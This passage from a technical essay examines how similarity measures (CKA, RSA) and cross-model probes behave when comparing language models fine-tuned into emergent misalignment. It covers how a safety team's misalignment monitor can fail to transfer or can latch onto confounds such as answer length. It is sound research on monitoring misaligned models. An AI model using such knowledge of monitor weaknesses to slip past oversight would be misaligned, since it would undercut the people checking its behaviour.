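The base model gives a harmful answer only to prompt 3, the harmful model to every prompt, and the harmless model to none. The average activation is (0, 3) in the harmful model and (0, −3) in the harmless one. Subtracting each model's average from its activations gives the base model's activations in both cases, so linear CKA between the harmful and harmless models is exactly 1. The Euclidean distances between prompts' activations are also the same within each of these two models: 2 between prompts 1 and 2, 2 between prompts 3 and 4, and √2 for every other pair.

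Steering a model adds the same vector to every activation at one layer, so the steered and unsteered models have a CKA of 1 at that layer. This is true at any steering strength, including strengths that cause misaligned answers. CKA can fall in later layers because they process the altered activations nonlinearly.

Centering makes sense if the question is what a new decoder could read from the activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects CKA and related measures to linear decoding, and a decoder fitted separately to each model can learn a different threshold for each. The later layer in the invented model can't adjust this way because its threshold is fixed at 0. The safety team's monitor has the same problem if the team sets its threshold on one model and then uses it on another.

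Correlation distance can reveal an offset. With only two numbers per activation, every correlation is 1 or −1, so the example needs a third number, which can be 0 for all prompts. The distance between prompts 1 and 2 is then 2 in the base model and about 0.16 in the harmful model. It is smaller in the harmful model because the large shared m makes all the activations point in nearly the same direction. The Spearman score between the two models is 0.

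The harmless model also scores 0 against the base model, and the harmful and harmless models score about 0.52 against each other. Correlation distance shows that both models changed, but it makes the two with opposite behavior look the most alike. With cosine distance, those two match perfectly. In brain imaging, a response shared by all stimuli is often a nuisance that inflates the correlations, but in a fine-tuned model it may cause the misbehavior.

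### Stretching one direction lowers the score

The stretched model shows the opposite error. Its values of m are the same as the base model's, so it gives the same answers, but t is ten times as large. Both sets of activations already average to zero. With X for the base model and Y for the stretched one,

- XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √8 ≈ 2.83
- YᵀY has 200 and 2, so ‖YᵀY‖ ≈ 200.01
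- YᵀX has 20 and 2, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 400 + 4 = 404

and all other entries are 0. This gives

CKA = 404 / (2.83 × 200.01) ≈ 0.71

The topic contributes 400 of the 404 in the numerator, and m contributes the other 4. Kornblith and colleagues show that, in general, linear CKA adds up the agreement between pairs of directions, weighting each pair by how much the activations vary along both.

RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation gives 0 for the same two models. In the base model, prompts 3 and 4 are tied as the farthest pair, but in the stretched model they are the closest pair. Two standard measures of geometry therefore give 0.71 and 0 for models that behave identically.

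The weighting can also hide a change in behavior. Setting m to 0 for every prompt in the stretched model removes the harmful answer to prompt 3, but CKA between the activations before and after the change is 0.99995. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two image classifiers shared were mainly those with the largest variation. There were about ten of these in the second-to-last layer of a network that sorted pictures into ten classes. A misalignment direction need not be among those with the largest variation in a language model, which also represents topic, grammar and much else.

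Trained networks can also differ in geometry without differing in function. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, a network had to remember the latest nonzero signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. Geometry differed by architecture, and a trained network could be more similar in geometry to an untrained network of the same architecture than to a trained one of another. However, the networks generally solved the memory task in the same way, with eight stable states, one for each combination of remembered signals. Fine-tunes of one base model share an architecture, so their geometries should differ less.

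### Comparing activations or comparing shifts

There are three ways to apply these measures to fine-tuned models. Let B be the base model's activations on a set of prompts, F₁ and F₂ the activations of two fine-tunes on the same prompts, and S₁ = F₁ − B and S₂ = F₂ − B their shifts.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| F₁ with F₂ | Do the finished models arrange the prompts alike? |
| F₁ with B, and F₂ with B | How much did each route rearrange the prompts? |
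| S₁ with S₂ | Did the two routes' changes vary across prompts in a similar pattern? |

Comparing F₁ with F₂ shows whether the finished models are similar overall, but B accounts for most of any similarity.

CKA can measure how much fine-tuning changed a model's activations by comparing each fine-tuned model with the base model. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that the two sets of activations can come from different networks or from one network with different parameters. The scores above 0.998 in *PRISM* come from comparisons with the base model, and they indicate that reinforcement learning barely changed the overall geometry.

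But two routes can score the same CKA against the base model even if they change the model in different ways. Suppose one fine-tune multiplies t by 10 and another multiplies m by 10. Each fine-tuned model has a CKA of 0.71 with the base model, but their CKA with each other is 800/40,004, or 0.02.

Comparing S₁ with S₂ removes what the models inherited, so it comes closest to testing whether two routes made the same change. But centering the shifts for CKA removes their average. In the invented example, the harmful model's shift is (0, 3) on every prompt and the harmless model's is (0, −3). After centering, both matrices contain only zeros, and CKA is 0/0. Without centering, the dot product of any two shifts within either model is 9, so CKA is 1 even though the models shifted in opposite directions. This happens because CKA compares dot products within each model, which stay the same when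 every shift is reversed.

For fine-tunes of the same base model, the researcher can take the cosine between the two average shifts directly, which here is −1. CKA can then be a separate test of how the shifts vary around their averages. To see how much of the change that test leaves out, let s̄ be the average shift in one model. The fraction of the total squared shift that centering removes is

n‖s̄‖² / ‖S‖²

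If the activations for two prompts shift by 2 and 4 along the same direction, the average shift is 3, and it accounts for (2 × 9)/(4 + 16), or 90%, of the total squared shift. CKA subtracts the average before comparing, so it would describe only the remaining 10%.

The size of the shifts also needs to be reported separately, because neither the cosine nor CKA measures it. If one route moved every activation in the same pattern as another but only a hundredth as far, both measures would be 1, even though the smaller shift might not change any answers.

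## Where RSA and CKA give wrong answers

RSA and CKA can miss a shared offset even when used correctly. They can also give misleading scores when there are too few prompts, the prompts are badly chosen, or two networks encode the same information differently. Some of these problems raise the scores of models that have little in common, while others lower the scores of models that work equally well.

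### Too few prompts

Suppose the activations of two models, X and Y, are unrelated n × d matrices of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA compares K = XXᵀ with L = YYᵀ (centering barely matters here). Each diagonal entry of K is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products with random signs, so it averages 0, and its square averages d.

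In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products cancel out on average, but the n diagonal products do not:

Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ≈ nd²

In the denominator, the square of a diagonal entry averages d² + 2d, which gives

Σ Kᵢⱼ² ≈ n(d² + 2d) + n(n − 1)d = nd(d + n + 1)

The same holds for L, so

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

or roughly d/(d + n). With 50 prompts and 5,120 numbers per activation, two sets of pure noise score 0.99. With 1,000 prompts they score 0.84, and with 10,000 prompts 0.34.

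The problem comes from the diagonal, which compares each prompt with itself. Those entries are positive in both models whatever the models represent. In an updated version of their paper, Kornblith and colleagues included a debiased CKA that leaves them out. The researcher sets the diagonal of K to 0 and then centers the matrix with slightly different constants. For i ≠ j,

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (total of row i)/(n − 2) − (total of column j)/(n − 2) + (grand total)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

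and the diagonal stays at 0. After the same treatment of L, the score is again the cosine between the two matrices. It now ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated activations score about 0.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The matrices were unrelated, but a more general form of the noise formula predicts that ordinary CKA will rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns grows. Debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity.

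Another test compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Shuffling the images destroys any real correspondence, but it lowered ordinary CKA only slightly. Debiased CKA was zero on the shuffled data and small but positive on the correctly ordered data. It also showed a known pattern that ordinary CKA had obscured, in which early visual areas of the brain best match early layers of the classifier. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA gave equal scores to shuffled and unshuffled data, and debiased CKA showed no similarity in either.

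Real activations do not usually inflate CKA as much as noise does, because they vary mostly along a few directions. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, measure the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If all d directions vary equally, D = d. If one direction has a variance of 100 and the other 5,119 have 0.01 each, D is only 2.3. Repeating the noise calculation with unequal variances replaces d with D, and the expected score for 50 prompts drops from 0.99 to about 0.04.

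A difference in D may also explain why Murphy and colleagues found that ordinary CKA gave different results for random data and shuffled brain data. Shuffling the images preserves correlations between voxels, which keep D low. Their random data had independent voxels, even in the version that matched each voxel's mean and spread. They suggest instead that CKA responds to a general pattern typical of brain recordings.

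A researcher could estimate D and correct for it, but an estimate from 50 prompts can never exceed 49, so debiasing or shuffling is safer. Using more prompts also helps, though a stable score can still be biased. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable across random subsets of 10,000 images, but noise with 5,120 columns would also give a stable score of around 0.34 with 10,000 inputs. With debiasing, a researcher still needs the comparison with a harmless fine-tune.

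### A few directions or prompts can decide the score

In the invented model with numbers t and m, deleting m after stretching t changed an answer but left CKA at 0.99995. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), found the same weakness in BERT, an early language model from Google. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore the rest.

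To test this, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with those that varied least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. They also tracked how accurately a probe could tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy was 80% at the start, compared with 50% for guessing.

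| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. Projection-weighted CCA failed the opposite test, although it seems best in the table. It gave a larger distance between layer 7 in two BERT models with different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model.

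Ding and colleagues explain CKA's insensitivity with a case in which two sets of activations have the same principal directions but different sizes along them, aᵢ and bᵢ. The squared Procrustes distance is then the sum of (aᵢ − bᵢ)². The numerator of CKA is the sum of aᵢ²bᵢ², so a direction that is ten times as large in both models adds 10,000 times as much to it. For the example with a CKA of 0.99995, the squared Procrustes distance is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is small but about 200 times the gap between CKA and 1.

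Another test by Ding and colleagues is closer to comparing two fine-tunes. They used 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on similar data, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. For ordinary sentences, they measured how far each copy's activations were from those of the most accurate copy. The rank correlation between this distance and the difference in accuracy on the tricky sentences was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, so the distances partly predicted failures on inputs that weren't used to measure them.

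CKA did better in a test that compared layers at different depths, where it was the best of the three measures on language models. When the pretraining seed varied as well as the fine-tuning seed, no measure had a correlation above 0.25. *ReSi* (2024) is a later, broader benchmark of this kind, with public code and models.

Single prompts can distort CKA too. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves linear CKA at 1, but adding it to only some of them can bring CKA close to 0. For example, the invented base model's activations for the four prompts could each gain a third number that later layers don't use. If that number is 10 for prompts 1 and 2 and 0 for prompts 3 and 4, CKA with the original model is 0.03, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

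Davari and colleagues worked out the general case. If a single activation x moves further and further away from the rest, CKA between the original and altered sets approaches

(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / average squared length) · √D

For a prompt of average length among 10,000, with D = 100, the limit is 0.001.

In one experiment, researchers took an image classifier's activations for 10,000 images and moved one class in a direction that did not affect a linear classifier's decisions. CKA between the original and altered activations soon fell to 0, though the linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy. A single image had to move much further to have a comparable effect. In another experiment, they retrained a network so that a chart of the CKA scores between its layers resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot. The network's accuracy fell from 85.9% to no lower than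 85.3%.

Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter some of the transformations they study. But they cite an earlier finding that a few dominant data points had caused a striking pattern in the CKA scores of large networks. Narrow fine-tuning could plausibly have a similar effect. Training on bad medical advice might move the activations for medical prompts much further than those for other prompts, and CKA would then mostly reflect the gap between the two groups. Computing CKA separately for each group, and again without the prompts with the most extreme activations, would show whether this had happened.

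### Prompts that mix up two features

One model might represent only whether a request is harmful, and another only whether it is long. If every harmful prompt in the test set is long and every harmless one is short, the two models group the prompts identically and RSA is 1. If the test set instead has one prompt of each combination (long and harmful, short and harmful, long and harmless, short and harmless), RSA falls to −0.5 and CKA to 0.

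In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues describe a mimic effect, in which confounded stimuli give dissimilar systems a high RSA score. They argue that problems like this explain contradictory findings in vision research. Researchers often describe image classifiers with high RSA scores against the visual cortex as good models of human vision, yet these classifiers fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), the same group easily obtained high RSA scores between two systems that classify objects differently.

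One remedy is to manipulate the images deliberately, guided by a theory of which features matter. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends combining natural inputs with controlled ones that separate important features, then testing on categories left out of the first analysis. A statistical correction uses regression to remove the similarity of the inputs from each model's similarity matrix. This can make CKA a better guide to whether two models are equally accurate on unfamiliar data, but it can only remove similarities the researcher has measured.

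RSA and CKA can make two fine-tuning routes look alike when the prompts are confounded, even if they compare the shifts in activations that fine-tuning causes. One fine-tune might shift activations on harmful requests and another on long ones. If the harmful requests in the prompt set are also the long ones, the two routes would look alike. The prompt set therefore needs harmless requests similar to the harmful ones in topic, wording and length.

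### Equivalent codes with different distances

Inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) starts with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most to one preferred direction. The preferred directions are 90° apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ.

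Each of the four main compass directions activates one neuron at a strength of 1 when φ = 0, and two neurons at about 0.71 each when φ = 45°. A linear decoder can recover the direction perfectly in both cases, but the dot product between the activations for neighboring directions is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 in the first arrangement and 0.5 in the second. CKA between the two arrangements is 0.82. RSA cannot be computed because all pairs are equally far apart in the first arrangement, and correlation is undefined when one list is constant.

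Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect when they trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, CKA fell as the difference in their angles grew (correlation −0.91). The angle had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images (correlation 0.03).

The effect shrinks quickly when many broadly tuned neurons cover the circle. In the simple model, similarity between two directions varies by up to 0.5 with four neurons but only by about 0.02 with 16. However, training can bring the effect back. Noisy training sometimes aligned 15 neurons into four groups, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four. The codes are also equivalent only for tasks that treat all angles alike, which rules out tasks such as telling a 6 from a 9.

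This is probably a small concern when comparing fine-tunes of one language model, because text has few exact symmetries of this kind and both fine-tunes start from the base model's arbitrary arrangement. It matters more when comparing models trained from scratch.

### When a task forces similar geometry

The two-layer linear networks of Braun and colleagues can have almost any internal geometry unless they also have to withstand noise in their weights. Noise in the inputs passes through the whole function W₂W₁, so two networks with the same function suffer equally from it, whatever their hidden activations. Noise in the weights is different. Large hidden activations amplify errors in W₂, and a large W₂ amplifies errors in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with

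‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

In a network with one hidden unit, multiplying the hidden activation by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If the activation and weight were both 1 before, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01. Networks that compute the same function and minimize this sum can differ only by a rotation or reflection of their hidden activations, so they have the same similarity matrix.

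Good performance on new data does not determine a network's representational geometry. Braun and colleagues show that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include ones with nearly arbitrary geometry. Minimizing the size of the weights also generally leads to a different similarity matrix from minimizing ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². RSA between a network of each kind therefore gives a consistent score that falls short of a perfect match, even when both compute the same function.

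*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion for nonlinear networks. The idea is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should resemble each other. The first theorem assumes that a linear map plus a constant can convert two networks' activations into each other, both before and after a nonlinear step. A common nonlinear step replaces negative values with 0, which puts a kink in each unit's response. A linear map can't create or remove kinks, so the kinks in the two networks must line up. If a task requires at least m nonlinear units in a layer of d, at least m/d of the units match one to one, apart from scale. For example, if the task needs 800 of 1,000 units, at least 80% match.

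A second theorem concerns minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two of them agree up to a linear map at the final layer, they also agree this way at earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training tends to produce weights in that set. They also argue that large models probably use much of their capacity, since bigger models keep improving, but they have not measured m for any real model.

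The two papers are compatible. Two networks whose hidden activations differ by an invertible matrix Q are linearly related, so they agree in the weaker sense that Yamins and Nayebi start from, even if their distances differ. Yamins and Nayebi make the same point about redundant units, which can "completely dominate" RSA on unprocessed activations. Multiplying t by 10 lowered CKA to 0.71, and a hundred identical copies of the unit that carries t would affect distances in exactly the same way.

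Contravariance gives little reason to expect two fine-tuning routes to make the same change. The hard task is predicting text, and both fine-tuned models inherited their solution from the base model. A few thousand examples of bad advice probably constrain the solution much less, and writing insecure code is a different task from giving bad medical advice. For the residual stream, where researchers make most comparisons of fine-tuned models, the theory predicts agreement only up to a linear map, so individual values need not match.

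### Interpreting a score for two fine-tunes

Suppose the shifts of two routes have a debiased CKA of 0.8 on several thousand prompts that vary harm, topic and length separately, while a harmless fine-tune scores 0.3 against each. A researcher can then conclude that the two shifts vary across those prompts in a similar pattern, at least along the directions where they vary most. The score does not measure the average shift, and it could miss a difference along a weak direction that controls refusals.

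A high score also does not show that the two models use the same mechanism. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* finds that standard measures cannot distinguish networks that share circuits from networks whose combined activity merely looks the same. Similar decoding can come from a small, unrepresentative group of units. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, the philosopher Bojana Grujičić (2024) argues that different similarity measures within RSA favor different mechanisms, so researchers need to justify the measure they choose.

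A low score means that the two models, or their shifts, have different geometry on those prompts. It is more informative for two fine-tunes than for two models trained separately, because fine-tunes start with the same seed, redundant units and arbitrary arrangements. But a few extreme prompts can still cause a low score, and so can ordinary variation between training runs, which is why the score has to be compared with the ceiling. Even if the geometry does differ, the safety team's monitor might still work on both models.

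## Decoding and its confounds

The most direct way to find out is to train a probe on one model and test it on the other, which neuroscientists call cross-decoding. Suppose the team trains a probe to separate the imitation model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones. They apply it unchanged to the reinforcement learning model, and it picks out the misaligned answers there too. It is tempting to conclude that the two models share a representation of misbehavior, but that requires four things to be true:

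- The probe works on answers that are really new to it.
- It responds to misalignment, and not to something that happens to go along with it.
- It responds to the same thing in both models.
- Both models use what the probe reads when they produce harmful answers.

A claim about representation requires all of these, while a monitor can do without some because it only has to predict. Neuroscientists have found ways for each of them to fail.

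### Tests on familiar material

*The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) reanalyzes a public dataset of electrical brain recordings (EEG) from ten people, who each saw 72 images 72 times. The images came from six categories, such as human faces or fruit and vegetables. Most studies that used the dataset split the recordings at random, so the test set contained new recordings of images that had also appeared in training. A decoder could do well on such a test by recognizing particular images, without learning anything about the category. Of the 19 papers that used the dataset, 18 appear to have this problem.

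To measure its effect, the researchers trained each decoder once and tested it twice, on familiar images and on images left out of training. They also rearranged the 72 images into 12 meaningless groups, each with one image from every original category, and repeated the experiment. The table shows the average accuracy of two of the 14 decoders.

| Decoder | Real categories, familiar images | Real categories, new images | Meaningless groups, familiar images | Meaningless groups, new images |
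|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder from the original study | 39.8% | 35.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| ADCNN, a later neural network | 51.3% | 43.3% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Accuracy on new images is still far above guessing, so the recordings do contain information about the real categories. But on familiar images, 13 of the 14 decoders also identified meaningless groups. Decoders that seemed better had more inflated accuracy, because about a quarter of each extra percentage point on familiar images was bias.

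The same mistake is easy to make with the usual test for emergent misalignment, which has eight questions and 50 answers to each. If most of the misaligned answers come from two of the questions, a probe can score well just by recognizing those two. It will also work on any other model that tends to fail on the same questions. Leaving whole questions out of the probe's training prevents this, though eight questions are too few to do it well. Kilgallen and colleagues warn that repeated properties of the stimuli may have a similar effect even when the questions are new.

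### A probe uses whatever separates the labels

Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, describe an experiment in which people pressed one button for pictures of living things and another for objects. If the left button had always meant "living", a decoder could have detected the hand movement instead of the category, so the researchers swapped the buttons every seven minutes.

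Other confounds are harder to notice. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, scanned people who were following one of two rules. A decoder could identify the rule a person was using from activity in the prefrontal cortex, but a conventional analysis of average activity found nothing. When the researchers controlled for reaction time, the decoding result disappeared.

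Average reaction times were about the same for the two rules, so the confound didn't show up at the group level. Suppose five people are 100 milliseconds slower with rule A and five are 100 milliseconds slower with rule B. The average difference is zero. But a decoder fitted to each person separately can use that person's difference in either direction, so all ten decoders will beat chance. Their average accuracy will also be above chance, because accuracy doesn't depend on which rule was slower.

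Probes trained separately on each fine-tuned model can also pick up a confound instead of misalignment. If misaligned answers are shorter than aligned ones in one model and longer in the other, both probes can succeed by detecting length. Cross-decoding would expose this, since a probe that has learned "short means misaligned" on the first model would do worse than chance on the second. It would not expose the confound if misaligned answers were shorter in both models.

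Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied that reaction time had a negligible effect on the decoding of rules in their own data. They agreed that decoders' greater sensitivity comes with lower specificity, but not that researchers should return to less sensitive methods. Researchers can test whether a possible confound actually affects a result, as *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* did. People took longer to make judgments about themselves than about others, and a decoder distinguished the two tasks with 63.14% accuracy. In the same brain region, a decoder distinguished slow blocks from fast ones with only 51.71% accuracy, not significantly better than guessing, so reaction time probably did not explain the result.

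Todd and colleagues, whom the blogger Neuroskeptic quotes in *fMRI*, limit this criticism to claims that a brain region represents something. They don't object to claims that its activity can predict something. The safety team could therefore use a monitor that relies on answer length, as long as harmful answers remain short, but couldn't cite it as evidence that two models had changed in the same way.

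### Remedies with their own biases

There are two common ways to remove a confound after collecting the data. One is to discard examples until the confound no longer correlates with the label. The other is to estimate how much each activation value depends on the confound and subtract that part. If x is the activation value and c the confound, the researcher fits

x = βc + ε

and gives the decoder x − βc instead of x. (Adding the confound to the decoder's inputs doesn't help, because that can only give it more to work with.)

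*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) tested both remedies by decoding gender from the brain scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, and brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8 (guessing would give 0.5). Removing the influence of brain size should therefore have made decoding harder.

Discarding people until brain size and gender were no longer correlated cut the sample by 40% to 46%, yet performance often went up. The method tended to discard the people who were hardest to classify. In simulated data with almost no real signal, accuracy stayed at chance, so the method seems to exaggerate real effects more than it creates false ones.

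Subtraction had the opposite bias and sometimes pushed performance significantly below chance. This happened because β was fitted on the whole dataset, including the test part, which leaves weaker correlations between activations and labels than random data would have. If a correlation is forced to about zero over all the data, a positive correlation in the training part has to come with a negative one in the test part, so the decoder guesses wrong more often than right. Fitting β on the training part alone and applying it to the test part fixed the problem, and Snoek and colleagues concluded that this is the only one of the three procedures that works properly. Todd and colleagues also used regression to remove reaction time, so the method may partly explain the complete loss of decoding in their data.

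Both remedies deal only with confounds the researcher has measured, and subtraction removes only a linear dependence. An activation that depends on the square of an answer's length would still carry information about length after the subtraction.

### What transfer between models shows

*Testing the generalization of neural representations* sets out the logic of cross-decoding. If a decoder trained to read a variable in one context also works in another, the same readout could extract that variable in both. This inference is most plausible for recordings from individual neurons. It is riskier for brain scans because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons, and different neurons can produce similar voxel patterns.

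Cross-decoding can produce strong evidence for a false conclusion. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* decoded the position and orientation of visual patterns from the primary visual cortex, where the neural code is already well understood. Cross-decoding strongly suggested that this area encodes position in the same way whatever the orientation, which is wrong. In simulations, the problem persisted even when the encoding was completely specific to each context. The paper recommends an additional test that assumes the code is the same in both contexts and looks for evidence against it.

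Researchers can record each activation in a language model exactly, but averaging activations over the tokens of an answer mixes signals much as a voxel does. Two models' averages could look alike even if one represents harm in the first few words of its answer and the other in the last few.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck describe a 2009 experiment by Eger and colleagues in which a decoder trained on brain responses to digits could tell quantities of dots apart, but a decoder trained on dots failed on digits. Eger and colleagues took this as support for a theory in which only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots also respond to digits.

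A difference in noise can have the same effect. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated two datasets of 900 voxels. In both, the same 392 voxels responded to two conditions in the same pattern, and only the amount of noise differed. Decoders did better when trained on the noisier dataset and tested on the cleaner one than the other way around. The gap vanished when the noise was equal and exceeded 10 percentage points when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other.

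This seems backwards, since clean data ought to make a better decoder. A simplified calculation shows why it happens. Suppose the average activation is δ for misaligned answers and −δ for aligned ones, in both models. Individual answers scatter around these averages with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. Let s = ‖δ‖/σ, which measures how clearly a model separates the two kinds of answer. The probe's weights are the difference between the two averages, estimated from n training answers. In the test model, a typical answer then lies on the correct side of the threshold by about

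z = s(train) · s(test) / √(s(train)² + d/n)

standard deviations. Exchanging the two models leaves the numerator the same. The denominator is smaller when the training model is the noisier one, so z is larger. Noise in training does tilt the probe's direction, but averaging over many answers reduces the tilt, whereas noise in testing affects every answer in full.

The accuracies below are for s = 1 in model A and s = 4 in model B, with 900 values per activation and 100 training answers.

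| | Tested on A (noisy) | Tested on B (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 62% | 90% |
| Trained on B | 79% | 99.9% |

The two models have exactly the same pattern, but transfer reaches 90% from A to B and 79% from B to A. Comparing B's probe with A's own probe on A's data tests whether the models differ only in noise. If they do, B's probe should do better, as it does in the table (79% against 62%). If it does worse and the training sets are equally large, the models differ in some other way.

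Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also got an asymmetry with equal noise when the informative voxels of one dataset were a subset of the other's, much as Eger and colleagues had proposed. An asymmetry between two fine-tunes could therefore come from a real difference in mechanism, from milder misbehavior in one of them, or from the judge labeling its answers less reliably. A researcher can add noise to the cleaner model's activations until both models' own probes are equally accurate, then check whether the asymmetry remains. The same caution applies when steering works better from one fine-tune to another than in reverse.

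Poor transfer both ways may only reflect a shared offset, which a fixed threshold cannot adjust to. To distinguish this problem from a difference in direction, one can check whether misaligned answers get higher values than aligned ones, without using a threshold.

### Comparing the weights of two probes

A probe's weights do not show where the signal is, which is a problem for a researcher who trains a probe on each model and compares their weights instead of testing one probe on another model. A decoder may give a large weight to a sensor that carries no information about the label if that sensor helps to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues explained this in 2014, and Grootswagers and colleagues summarize the argument.

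Suppose two numbers in an activation are

x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

where the noise is the same in both. The best decoder computes x₁ − x₂, which leaves the pure signal. Its weights are (1, −1), although x₂ says nothing about the label. Haufe and colleagues recover the pattern by multiplying the weights w by the covariance matrix of the activations:

a = cov(X)w

If signal and noise both have variance 1, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the pattern is a = (1, 0), which correctly places all the signal in x₁.

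If the noise in x₂ is unrelated to the noise in x₁ in a second model, the best weights there are (1, 0). The two probes' weights then have a cosine of only 0.71, even though both models carry the signal in the same place and their patterns have a cosine of 1. Stronger shared noise spread over more dimensions could lower the cosine between the weights much further. A direction taken from a trained probe's weights therefore needs the correction, but the misalignment direction does not, because it is a difference between two averages and so is already a pattern in this sense.

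Comparing probes can also answer several distinct questions, which are worth keeping apart. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* tested separately whether brain regions encoded both kinds of rule, whether the same voxels contributed most to both (using transformed weights), and whether a decoder trained on one kind worked on the other. Misbehavior might well be decodable in each of two fine-tunes even though a probe trained on one fails on the other.

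### Decodable but unused

Snoek and colleagues cite Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein on the assumption that a decoder uses only information about the variable of interest. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue against a broader assumption, that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of brain activity represents. They object that a pattern can carry information the brain doesn't use, and Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) also build this distinction into their account of representation.

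A language model's activations contain plenty of information that a probe can find but the model doesn't use. By the middle of a harmful answer, the harmful words are part of the text the model is processing. Its activations may encode that the text is harmful, just as they encode that it is in English. A probe could detect this in two fine-tunes, and probably in the base model given the same text, without detecting whatever caused the fine-tunes to write those words.

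Failure to decode something is not conclusive either. *Representation biases* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that common analyses may give a biased picture of a system's computations because they treat the features with the most variance as the most important. In one of its examples, a feature is present when exactly one of two others is. A linear probe cannot read this feature from the other two, but a network can compute it and act on it.

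### Length, format, topic and tone

In studies of misaligned language models, the likeliest confounds are surface features of the answers. Insecure-code models sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, so a probe trained on their outputs might read format. Answers from a model trained on bad medical advice may drift toward medicine, in which case the probe could be reading topic. Tone is a risk in the seizure example, where the harmful answer reassures the parent and the sound one urges a visit to a doctor. A probe for reassurance would separate the two perfectly, and would then raise an alarm whenever a model correctly told a parent not to worry about a cold. (Separating a harmful persona from a mere style of writing takes further tests.)

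Length is the easiest confound to quantify. Suppose misaligned answers average 80 tokens and aligned ones 120 in both models, with a standard deviation of 20. A probe that uses only length, with its threshold at 100 tokens, classifies 84% of answers correctly in each model. It transfers in both directions with no loss of accuracy, even if the models have nothing in common except that their misaligned answers are shorter.

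*An Emergent Mirage* describes a confound in the training data rather than in a probe. Rao and colleagues used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one written by GPT-4o, and trained a model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. The first risky round made the model misaligned, the safe round quickly reversed this, and the second risky round did not bring the misalignment back, as if the safe data had made the model immune. They traced the quick reversal largely to the safe answers being longer than the risky ones.

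Once the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They did not establish how length produced the effect. One possibility is that longer answers each provide more training because they contain more tokens to imitate.

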